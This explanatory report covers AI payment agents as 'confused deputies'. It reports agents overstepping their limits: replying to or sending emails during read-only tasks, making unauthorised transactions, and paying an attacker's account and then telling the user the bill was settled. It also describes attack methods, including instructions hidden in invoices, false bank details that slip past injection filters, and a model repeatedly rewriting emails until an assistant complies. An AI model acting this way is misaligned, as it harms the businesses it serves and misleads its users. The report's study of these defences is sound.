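# AI agents that approve payments on the strength of fake inputs: the confused deputy problem

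## What a confused deputy is and why payment agents can become one

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into misusing it. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the program already has permission to do what the attacker wants. For decades the problem mostly affected operating systems and, later, websites. It now affects payments as well, because companies have begun to let AI agents pay invoices, release refunds, reset accounts and approve requests.

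An agent is a language model that can act by calling software tools. It bases its decisions on artifacts, which are the individual items it reads as evidence, such as an invoice, an email, a receipt, an image, a voice note, or a message from another agent. Outsiders write many of these artifacts and can fake any of them. A synthetic input is an artifact that someone has fabricated or altered, often with generative AI, to pass as genuine. In 2026, deployed agents, including Meta's account recovery assistant and Bankr, an agent that moves cryptocurrency, acted for people who had no right to command them.

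### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave the problem its name, recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into code the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. It wrote these to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there.

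The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Most of the article explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its home directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when somebody else later granted the licence. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority,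 the licence from Tymshare and the permissions of whoever ran it. The compiler could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between them, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls this kind of arrangement ambient authority, meaning "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself if the person in front of it is judged worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program asks to open a file, the request succeeds or fails without the program choosing a credential to present.

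Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler holds one capability for the statistics file and receives another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name does not grant access. Miller and colleagues caution that a program that holds separate capabilities but tries each until one works is as easy to confuse as a program with none. The program must use each capability only for its intended purpose.

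### Agents, tool calls and text from strangers

A payment agent resembles the compiler in that it works for several parties at once and carries authority from more than one of them. It differs in how it decides what to do. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of an agent's work as

a<sub>t</sub> ~ f( · | p, Tr<sub>t−1</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>)

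Here f is the language model and a<sub>t</sub> is its next action. The sign ~ means the model samples that action from a range of possible ones. The model conditions on the user's prompt p, the record Tr of every earlier action and its result, and any memory M that persists between tasks. An invoice the agent has just opened is part of Tr and reaches the model as text, along with the instruction in p.

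A payment agent often acts through a tool call, a structured request from the model to run an operation such as a transfer, with the details filled in. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surrounding software shows the model a list of tools, the model produces a call, and the software executes it and returns the result to the model's context, where it can affect the next step. The paper stresses that the model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and that some other component has to decide whether the call is permissible. A badly built system has no such component, so the model's choice also serves as the company's approval.

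In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read while doing a task for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV and the model follows it, though the applicant has no access to the system. Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers fixed it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.

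A document can steer an agent in two ways. It can inject instructions, or it can state false facts, such as changed bank details, that mislead the agent without ordering it to do anything.

### The approval chain and a £48,000 invoice

Businesses used approval chains to guard against bad payment requests long before agents existed. An approval chain is the series of steps between a request and an executed action, together with the people or programs that decide at each step. A supplier's invoice usually goes through four steps. First, the company receives the invoice. A clerk then matches it against the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price, and against the delivery record, which shows what arrived. Next, a manager whose spending limit covers the amount approves the payment. Someone, preferably a different person, then releases the payment through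 the bank.

An agent can take over any or all of these steps. If ordinary software does the matching by a fixed rule, that step is a deterministic check, which gives the same answer whatever text the model has read. Matching establishes that the company owes the money, but it does not establish which account should receive it, because orders and delivery notes seldom include the supplier's bank details.

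In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer owes a regular supplier £48,000 for parts that it ordered and received. An invoice arrives by email with the right amount and order number, but with new bank details for an account that a fraudster controls. The manufacturer's agent finds that the invoice matches the order and the delivery, approves it and calls the payment tool.

This type of fraud is fairly common. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts 2,305 invoice and mandate scams in 2025, with losses of £41.3 million. In these scams, the victim tries to pay a genuine payee, but a criminal redirects the money, often by using a compromised email account. Business accounts made up 1,217 of the cases and £28.0 million of the losses, or about £23,000 a case, and £10.6 million was returned to those businesses. The invented invoice is about twice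 that average, which is large but plausible.

Both totals are the lowest that UK Finance has reported, down from 4,721 cases and £68.8 million in 2020. It breaks them down by payment type and banking channel but does not separate payments approved by a person from those approved by a program, so the share involving agents can't be calculated from its figures. It classifies the scams as authorised push payment fraud because the account holder sends the money through the proper channel with valid credentials. The Tymshare compiler also had valid permission when it opened the billing file.

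### The formal condition, and why invoice fraud strains it

Siu and colleagues give the confused deputy an exact definition for agents. They write R for the set of permissions in a system, as pairs: (x, y) is in R if x may access or influence y. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent acts on a target resource and

(user, target) ∉ R, while (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is someone the system has authenticated and who started the task. Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database. The agent may, for administrative work, and it runs the query. The agent used its own permissions when it ought to have acted with the employee's.

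The £48,000 invoice does not satisfy this condition. The authenticated user is the finance manager who told the agent to process the week's invoices, and that manager is allowed to pay suppliers from the company's account. So (user, target) is in R, and the first half of the condition fails. Both halves would be true if the user were the fraudster steering the agent, but the definition does not allow this because the fraudster is an outsider who has no login and did not give the agent its task.

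The target poses a further difficulty because the company's bank account is the same resource whether the £48,000 goes to the supplier or to a thief. The payee is a detail inside the tool call. If every payee's account counted as a separate resource, somebody would have to decide in advance which accounts the manager may pay. The company would then in effect have written an allowlist, a list of the only recipients it will pay.

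Another example in the same paper is closer to the invoice. A cooking assistant has the job of ordering ingredients, and text on a recipe website determines which of the user's payment methods the assistant charges. The purchase serves the user's task, but Siu and colleagues still call it a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. Their combined formula for a secure action does not fully support this judgment. It allows an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, and it separately requires every action to serve the task. Any action that meets the second requirement therefore also passes the test of sources, so that test can never be the only one an action fails. The violation would have to be caught by a different clause, which covers which sources may send data to which destinations.

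This matters more for payments than for groceries. Paying £48,000 against a matched invoice looks exactly like the job the manager assigned. Even a perfect judge of purpose could reject a payment to a thief only if it knew that the account belonged to a thief, which is the fact in dispute.

The older account fits the invoice case better. Miller and colleagues argue that the compiler had proper access to the billing file but used it for the wrong purpose, because one party supplied the authority and a different party named the resource. In the invoice case, the company supplies the authority to pay and the fraudster names the account. This explanation doesn't depend on anyone's login status.

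Practitioners already use the term in the wider sense. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy pattern, although the culprit is an intruder and not an employee exceeding their rights. They also note that the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every logged action.

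### What changes when the deputy is a language model

Surapani and colleagues argue that agents differ in three ways from the operating systems where the problem began. Agents make decisions probabilistically, authority is spread over many parties, and the hostile request arrives as content that the agent reads.

The Tymshare compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time anyone gave it that file's name, so an engineer could reproduce the fault and test a repair. An agent's choice depends on everything in its context and partly on chance, so it might approve an invoice one day and question the same invoice the next. A run of correct refusals in testing is therefore weak evidence about the next case. Surapani and colleagues note that a failure rate of a few percent, tolerable when the only harm is a bad paragraph, is unacceptable for irreversible actions because an attacker can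 try again.

Authority is also harder to trace. The compiler acted for two parties, but a payment may involve the employee who set the task, the company that configured the agent and holds the credentials, a main agent that plans the work, other agents that carry out parts of it, and the payment service. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks the main agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The main agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The service can verify who called it, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. A record of the user's original request, passed along to the last step, would have exposed the mistake. It would not help with the £48,000 invoice,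 because the manager did ask for that payment.

The user at Tymshare typed a command, and the operating system had a definite point at which it could refuse. A fraudulent supplier sends the company an invoice rather than a command to its software, and the agent has to read the invoice to do its job.

For these reasons David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The classical problem can be cured, but for this one he advises designers to limit the damage instead. He recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to the level of that party. A supplier cannot move money out of its customer's account, so under this rule an agent that has just read a supplier's invoice could not do so either, and the manufacturer would need some other component to make the payment.

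## How a document steers an agent: hidden instructions and false facts

When the manufacturer's agent opens the £48,000 invoice, its language model receives the job and the document as a single sequence of tokens. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how the agent's software assembles this sequence. It starts with a system message, in which the company sets out the agent's role and tools. The manager's request follows. Whenever the agent calls a tool, the software adds the result to the end, so the invoice's text appears shortly after the request to pay it. Short markers show where each part starts and whether it came from the company, the user or a tool.

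Only markers separate the parts of the model's input. The model has only learned, from many examples, that it should usually obey text behind the user's marker and usually not obey text behind a tool's marker.

Developers try to prevent prompt injection by training models to rank instructions by their source, a method called an instruction hierarchy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that this training reduces injection but doesn't eliminate it, and that the weakness is architectural, so a better system prompt won't remove it. The survey also warns that comparing success rates across studies is risky because researchers use different agents, attacks and definitions of success.

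### Giving an order and stating a falsehood

A fraudster who controls an invoice can add an instruction to send the money to another account, perhaps placing it where no clerk would notice. If the model follows the instruction, the agent carries out the fraudster's task instead of the manager's. A model that never followed instructions in invoices would be immune to this attack.

The fraudster can also leave out the hidden instruction and simply print a false account number on the invoice in place of the supplier's. The agent then does what the manager asked and pays the account shown. A model that never followed instructions in invoices would still pay the fraudster, and so would a clerk who had only the invoice.

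A filter can in principle recognise a hidden instruction from the document alone, because a genuine invoice has little reason to address the customer's software. But a false account number looks like any other account number, so unless the document shows signs of forgery, detecting it requires information from outside the document.

Some messages combine an instruction with a claim. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Handling such requests is the agent's job, so the instruction is ordinary. Whether the agent should grant the refund depends on whether the department head really approved it. A defence that makes the agent ignore the claim of approval will also turn away employees whose refunds were approved.

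Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether existing filters can detect false claims of authority. They built 4,200 pairs of business emails, identical except for one clause. In one version the clause said that the assistant already had authority to reply, and in the other it said only that a reply would be fine. They ran both versions through Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two injection filters from Meta. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59. These scores are partly a result of the test's design, since the filters received only the email, and whether the claim was false depended on what the user had authorised. But a filter that scans incoming documents also lacks the information it needs to recognise a false account number.

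They also gave the emails to two versions of a Llama model, one of them trained with Meta's SecAlign method to resist injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so the models should not have sent anything. The ordinary model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and the training raised that to 88.2%. The two models replied to nearly as many of the neutral emails, 49.8% and 85.1%, so the main problem was their failure to keep to a read-only task rather than the false claim.

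### A filter that stopped every known attack

Most published defences target planted instructions, and their designers usually test them on a fixed list of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the attacks adapt to the defence. Its benchmark places an agent with working tools in a simulated environment with an honest user. The attacker can write to something the agent will read, such as a transaction record or a hotel review, but doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask for. The attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded.

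Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on the benchmark's six suites of tasks, which cover banking, workplace chat, travel, software projects, shopping and everyday errands. Two of the defences reword the prompt to warn the model about outside text, four filter that text before the model reads it, and four restrict what the agent may do. They used five target models, but because of cost they ran the last three suites on only two of the older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The results below come from the banking, chat and travel suites, which pair 57 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 389 cases.

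PIGuard, one of the filters, scores each sentence that a tool returns and deletes those that look like injected instructions. With the filter on, fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on all five models, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attacks' success rate was by far the highest in the banking suite, at 56.3%, and that suite accounted for roughly three-quarters of their successes. PIGuard also deleted text that the agent needed. With no attack under way, turning on the filter reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed from 66.7% to 43.9%.

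Ma and colleagues trace one of the banking cases. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker wanted the money to go to a different account. In the fixed version of the attack, the file contained an explicit command to the AI. PIGuard removed it, and the agent had nothing left to act on. In the adapted version, the file read as an ordinary bill that listed the attacker's account as the one to pay. No sentence in it looked like an instruction, so PIGuard left the document unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

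The bill works almost entirely through false facts, though AutoDojo counts it as a prompt injection. PIGuard was built to look for commands, and the bill didn't need one because the user had already told the agent to pay. Defences that control where payment details may come from did far better than those that judge how text reads. CaMeL, one of the first kind, stopped every banking attack on all five models.

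### How much "pay this invoice" leaves to the invoice

Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much the agent had to rely on outside content to fill in each request. In a fully specified task, the user states the action and every detail, as when a customer gives a bank their full new address. In a task with the details left open, the user names the action, but the agent must read the amount or the recipient from a document. Their example is a request to pay the bill in a named file. In a task with the action left open, the agent must also find out what to do from outside content, as when the user tells it to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

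The table gives the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded when the agent had no defence beyond the model itself.

| Model | Fully specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.0% | 36.6% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 11.0% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.9% | 8.8% | 33.3% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

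Adding PIGuard lowered the rates on GPT-4o-mini to 17.3%, 31.1% and 54.2% but didn't change their order. When the action is left open, an attacker can write the harmful step as another item of ordinary content, so a filter that looks for commands has little to detect.

When the manager tells the agent to "pay this invoice", the manager chooses the action, but the invoice supplies the amount, the account, the due date and the reference. The manager could specify the payment fully by typing in £48,000 and the supplier's account number, taken from a source other than the invoice. That would be safer, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

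The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. The figure for open actions rests on 24 cases built from four user tasks, so a single case moves it by about four percentage points. The mix of tasks also differs between suites. Travel accounts for 91 of the 127 fully specified cases, and some of the difference may arise because travel is a harder setting to attack. Banking is the only one of these three suites with all three kinds of task, and there the order held on Gemini-2.5-Flash, at 13.9%, 23.2% and 66.7%. The pattern disappeared in the separate suite of everyday errands, where GPT-4o-mini was about equally easy to attack whatever the user had specified, apparently because it read much the same outside content for every task.

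GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so its results are a weak guide to what a company would deploy now. Across all 389 cases, with no added defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, 16.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 8.7% on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Claude-Haiku-4.5. The 1.8% represents seven cases, all of them tasks with the details left open. Ma and colleagues also ran a larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, behind the PIGuard filter. Attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases overall and 13.2% of banking cases, and the filter cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

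Some of these rates understate the danger, because Ma and colleagues required each adaptive attack to be new, while a real attacker could reuse an old one that worked better. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the fixed attacks succeeded 22.6% of the time, more often than the adaptive ones.

Clearer limits on a task help even when nobody is attacking. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and an unauthorised one to contact an outsider. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised request in 34% of them. When the user's instructions also required their approval for outside communication, the rate dropped to zero. The same change cut the rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, from 65% to 12%.

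### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can block every attack of this kind without also blocking legitimate requests. They extend contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, from sharing information to taking actions. The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. An attacker supplies a false value for one of these elements that would make the action proper if it were true. In the invoice case, the false value is the recipient's account.

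Their proof compares two states of the world. In one, the supplier has changed banks and sends an invoice with its new account number. In the other, a fraudster sends an identical invoice with an account of their own. Suppose the agent has checked everything it is able to check and what it observes, o, is the same in both. Its policy can depend only on o, so it pays with the same probability p in both worlds:

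P(pays the fraudster) = p, and P(fails to pay the real supplier) = 1 − p.

When fraudsters look the same as honest suppliers, the share of fraudsters an agent pays and the share of honest suppliers it turns away always add up to one. An agent that pays a tenth of the fraudsters, for example, also turns away nine-tenths of the honest suppliers. A more intelligent model can't do better, because it still lacks the evidence to tell them apart.

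Checking the account against the company's records doesn't distinguish the two worlds, since the new number differs from the one on file in both. Calling a phone number the company had before the invoice arrived probably would. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks can resolve the ambiguity, and they say their theorem doesn't prove that indistinguishable cases always exist. Whether they exist depends on what an agent can verify. They are pessimistic because an attacker can invent unlimited false circumstances, while each check covers only some of them.

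This worry applies more to a general office assistant than to a payment agent, because an assistant may encounter false claims about almost anything. A company that pays invoices mainly needs to know who owns an account, and it can verify this every time an account changes. It can also hold a payment for a day, so it rarely has to choose between paying at once and refusing for good. The proof supports only the conclusion that an agent can't tell true from false when it has no way to check, which is narrower than the paper's title.

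Their experiments show that false claims can be very effective when an agent lacks such a check. An email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had permission to read messages but not to send any. A second copy of the same model wrote emails to it and revised them after each failure. The assistant eventually sent a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. Most of the successful emails contained false evidence that the user had already agreed. The best of them also worked without further changes on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The attacking copy had seen the assistant's system prompt, which an outside fraudster might not have. The harm was also an unwanted email, not a payment.

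### What the laboratories' own figures measure

Developers' tests show rapid progress since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection in the company's internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 38 per thousand attacks to about 2. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested the model with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

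Both figures probably make the model look somewhat more resistant than it is. The internal tests use automated attackers from GPT-Red, the same programme that OpenAI used to train Astra to resist injection. Gray Swan's attacks are a fixed set, and AutoDojo found that defences often look stronger than they are when tested against fixed attacks. A competition can also miss many attacks. In OpenAI's own research, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers had found one in 13%.

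Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If each attempt without safeguards had had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have passed 90% well before the twentieth attempt. The slower increase suggests that attacks fail in some scenarios almost regardless of the number of attempts, and succeed quickly in others. A fraudster who can send invoices to many companies only needs to find the vulnerable ones.

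Anthropic's later models have improved, though less steadily than its headline results suggest. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark but fell between two predecessors on coding and computer-use tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised the company for presenting what it saw as weaker protection against injection under a reassuring headline. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark. It has since replaced that model, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November.

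Results also vary widely between models. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 old and new models as agents that use a computer's command line. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and between 3.2% and 41.9% depending on the model. None of the tasks involved approving payments, but the spread is a reason not to assume that one laboratory's best score applies to the model a payment company uses.

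OpenAI's card also reports a test closer to payments. Agents worked in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and easily confused resources, and OpenAI counted their unauthorised transactions. Astra made them in 6.8% of these deliberately difficult tests, against 38.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol.

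None of this refutes Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, because their argument doesn't predict how often a model will obey a planted order. Training could reduce that rate almost to zero and leave the false account number as effective as before. Mythos 5.1 shows some sign of this gap. In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, his review of the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that resistance to injection improved, but he lists the acceptance of unverifiable claims of authorisation among the model's relative weaknesses.

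The choice of test cases makes the gap hard to measure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes Gray Swan's competition, which the UK AI Security Institute and several laboratories helped develop. The competition's 41 scenarios include agents with financial tools, and in every one the harmful action is clearly against the user's wishes. A model can therefore pass by recognising that the action is wrong. Paying a regular supplier £48,000 for parts that have arrived doesn't look wrong, so a model that scores perfectly could still send the money to the fraudster.

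## Whether fake documents and images can be detected

If software could reliably recognise fake documents, a company could screen everything its agents read and discard forgeries before an agent acted on them. Several firms sell such detectors. Until recently, researchers tested detectors mainly on photographs of people, places and objects. The results for documents are worse.

### What image generators can produce

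Many transactions now depend on pictures. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that banks accept images of cheques, employers reimburse staff who send pictures of receipts, and insurers pay for damage based on submitted photographs.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators available on 1 October 2026. According to the developers, these models can produce legible text in several languages, lay out whole pages, and change one part of an uploaded picture while leaving the rest as it was. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images, so a user can repeat the same object or document template across a series of fakes, which means that five matching photographs of a damaged car are not five independent pieces of evidence.

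In April 2026, Chinese news outlets examined a fake poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement claiming that a company had dissolved. Their reporters also used chat-based editing to replace portraits, names and dates on images of identity documents.

People are poor at spotting fake images. The consultancy Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* reports that experienced professionals identified AI-manipulated photographs of vehicle damage with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 17 radiologists viewed a mix of real and synthetic scans. Only 41% noticed the synthetic ones unprompted. Once they knew that some were fake, they classified 75% correctly.

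### How often fakes turn up

Most published figures on fake receipts come from companies that sell expense software. The most quoted are from AppZen, which audits expense claims. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that AI-made receipts rose from 0% of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The later figure is based on 1,471 receipts that 745 employees at 174 companies submitted to claim a total of $148,143.

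AppZen's figures for the months in between are inconsistent. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025), from the English accountants' institute, puts the share at 14% of fraudulent documents in September 2025. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report from the same month, puts it at about 30% of fraudulent receipts. AppZen built its detector for chatbot-made receipts only after they began to circulate, so its March 2025 figure may be zero partly because it could not yet detect them.

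All of these percentages are shares of detected fakes, not of all receipts. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's chief technology officer said that fakes remain "an extremely small percentage" of the total. He also said that employees keep the amounts low enough for companies to approve the claims automatically. AI-made fakes do average about $100, against $182 for the older kind made from templates, but this may also be because most people claim for cheap meals and taxis.

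The Star's article gives two figures closer to a true frequency. SAP Concur's auditing tool flagged about 1% of the receipts it examined as possibly AI-generated. Expensify detected hundreds a month among the millions it processed, which is less than 0.1%. The companies may have different customers, and Concur's figure includes receipts that were only suspected of being fake, some of which were probably genuine.

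Surveys produce much higher numbers. Emburse, which sells expense controls, surveyed British and American professionals for *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026), and 34% admitted to having made a fake receipt with AI. The survey counts anyone who has ever done this, so it could be right even if fakes are a tiny share of receipts. It is still hard to reconcile with AppZen's figure of 745 employees, unless detectors miss most fakes or the survey overstates how many people make them.

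Insurers publish even less. Aviva (2026) detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025 and describes a "growing number" with AI-generated images or manipulated documents, but doesn't give the share. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026), a commercial vendor's audit of the industry's statistics in 18 national markets, found no published measurement of how many claim photographs are AI-generated or manipulated. It could not trace the common claim that 20 to 30% of claims contain AI-altered media to any dataset. A reported 300% rise in deepfake claims came from an Allianz UK release about ordinary photo-editing apps. NICB's *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, from the American insurers' crime bureau, still cites a 300% rise at a British insurer as an example of the surge in AI-assisted claims.

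The best measurement VentaVid found is of a simpler trick, reusing images. In 2023, Verisk, which sells image forensics to insurers, examined 768,000 claim images and found that 0.26% were duplicates. One photograph appeared in 44 claims. Verisk later surveyed 300 claims professionals for *Insurance fraud is entering a new era*. In that survey, 98% said AI editing tools are fuelling fraud, and only 32% felt very confident that they could detect a deepfake.

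### Forged identity documents

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI can forge an identity document. In January, Vinogradov (2026) concluded in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that the danger may be overestimated. He prompted publicly available models, including Nano Banana Pro and Flux 2, to create documents from scratch, place a clean template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait and add text. He inspected the results as a document examiner would.

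The fakes looked plausible at first glance but failed close inspection. The models smoothed away fine security patterns and distorted small lettering, and portraits that should have looked laser-engraved resembled grey digital photographs. Vinogradov chose his examples to illustrate these faults and didn't measure how often a fake would pass.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of research on identity fraud, includes a test of automated detectors on fully synthetic identity cards of a kind they had not encountered in training. Even the strongest publicly available detectors, at settings chosen to favour security, accepted more than 25% of the fakes as genuine.

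The two results are compatible, because a trained examiner with a sharp image can find flaws that an automated system misses. Vinogradov warns that blur, compression or poor lighting can hide these flaws, and that some verification services appear to check only the general look of a document. Criminals have profited from such weak checks. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground site that sold more than 10,000 fake documents for about $15 each before its operator pleaded guilty. They call the documents AI-generated, while Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in templates and used AI for details such as portraits, but either method would serve the site's customers if the image passed the check.

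### Detectors trained on photographs

Vinogradov's models failed to copy the holograms, special inks and engraved portraits in passports. Invoices and receipts usually have none of these, so a detector must look for statistical traces that the image generator left.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested whether detectors that find these traces in photographs also find them in documents. They collected 545 photographs of documents, such as receipts, tickets and books, and 545 ordinary photographs. They made synthetic versions of both with the same generators and set each of six detectors to accept 95% of the genuine images. The best detector, DDA, caught 72.7% of the synthetic photographs but only 59.4% of the synthetic documents. B-Free caught 65.3% of the photographs and 51.5% of the documents. Two detectors did slightly better on documents, but they caught less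 than a fifth of the fakes of either kind.

Document layout explains part of the drop. Fu and colleagues found that the traces cluster around printed characters, while blank areas provide little evidence. Many detectors examine only a crop from the centre of the image, which may contain hardly any text. DDA caught 44.6% of fakes when given a region without text and 63.1% when given one dense with text.

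The researchers, some of whom work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, then built a larger benchmark called AIGDoc. It has 27,000 synthetic images from 13 generation methods, divided into 17 sets. Each set contains as many genuine images as fakes, so guessing would score 50%. They tested nine existing detectors and one of their own, which they trained on documents and directed to the densest text. For each set, the table shows the accuracy of their detector and of whichever existing detector did best.

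| Test set | Best existing detector | Trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 17 sets | 70.2% | 85.3% |
| Whole documents, GPT-Image-2 | 74.2% | 83.9% |
| Whole documents, Nano-Banana-2 | 66.0% | 60.5% |
| Edits to photographed documents, FLUX.1-Kontext | 54.5% | 93.5% |
| Edits to photographed documents, Nano-Banana-2 | 54.9% | 60.6% |
| Edits to digital documents, Nano-Banana-2 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

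Training detectors on documents helps a lot against some generators and hardly at all against others. A company can't choose which generator a fraudster uses, so the average of 85.3% is a poor guide to its risk. The last row is the most worrying for payments. There, the generator changed details such as amounts and dates in files that were digital from the start, as many emailed invoices are, and no detector did meaningfully better than guessing.

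Some of this weakness may come from poor calibration. Fu and colleagues found that the best cut-off between real and fake shifts with the amount of text in an image, so a company might get better results by tuning a detector on its own paperwork.

*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the document's content. The system, from the Chinese payments company Ant Group, uses a language model that can read images. The model looks for visual flaws such as mismatched fonts, then for contradictions in the text. It compares the two sets of clues, discards the weak ones, marks the altered regions and writes a report. In one example, a baseball card gives a player's batting average as .381, though 135 hits in 480 attempts make about .281. The card also lists him as turning professional in 1992, five years after his birth.

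Zeng and colleagues built RealText-V1, a dataset of 5,397 images with the altered areas marked and explained. They report that, on an older public test set of 462 images, DocShield improved on the F1 score of specialised forgery detectors by 41.4% and on that of GPT-4o by 23.4%. F1 penalises both missed forgeries and false alarms. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the second comparison doesn't show how DocShield would fare against current models.

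Checks of this kind could catch a receipt whose items don't add up to its total, but not the £48,000 invoice, which contains no contradiction.

### When nearly every document is genuine

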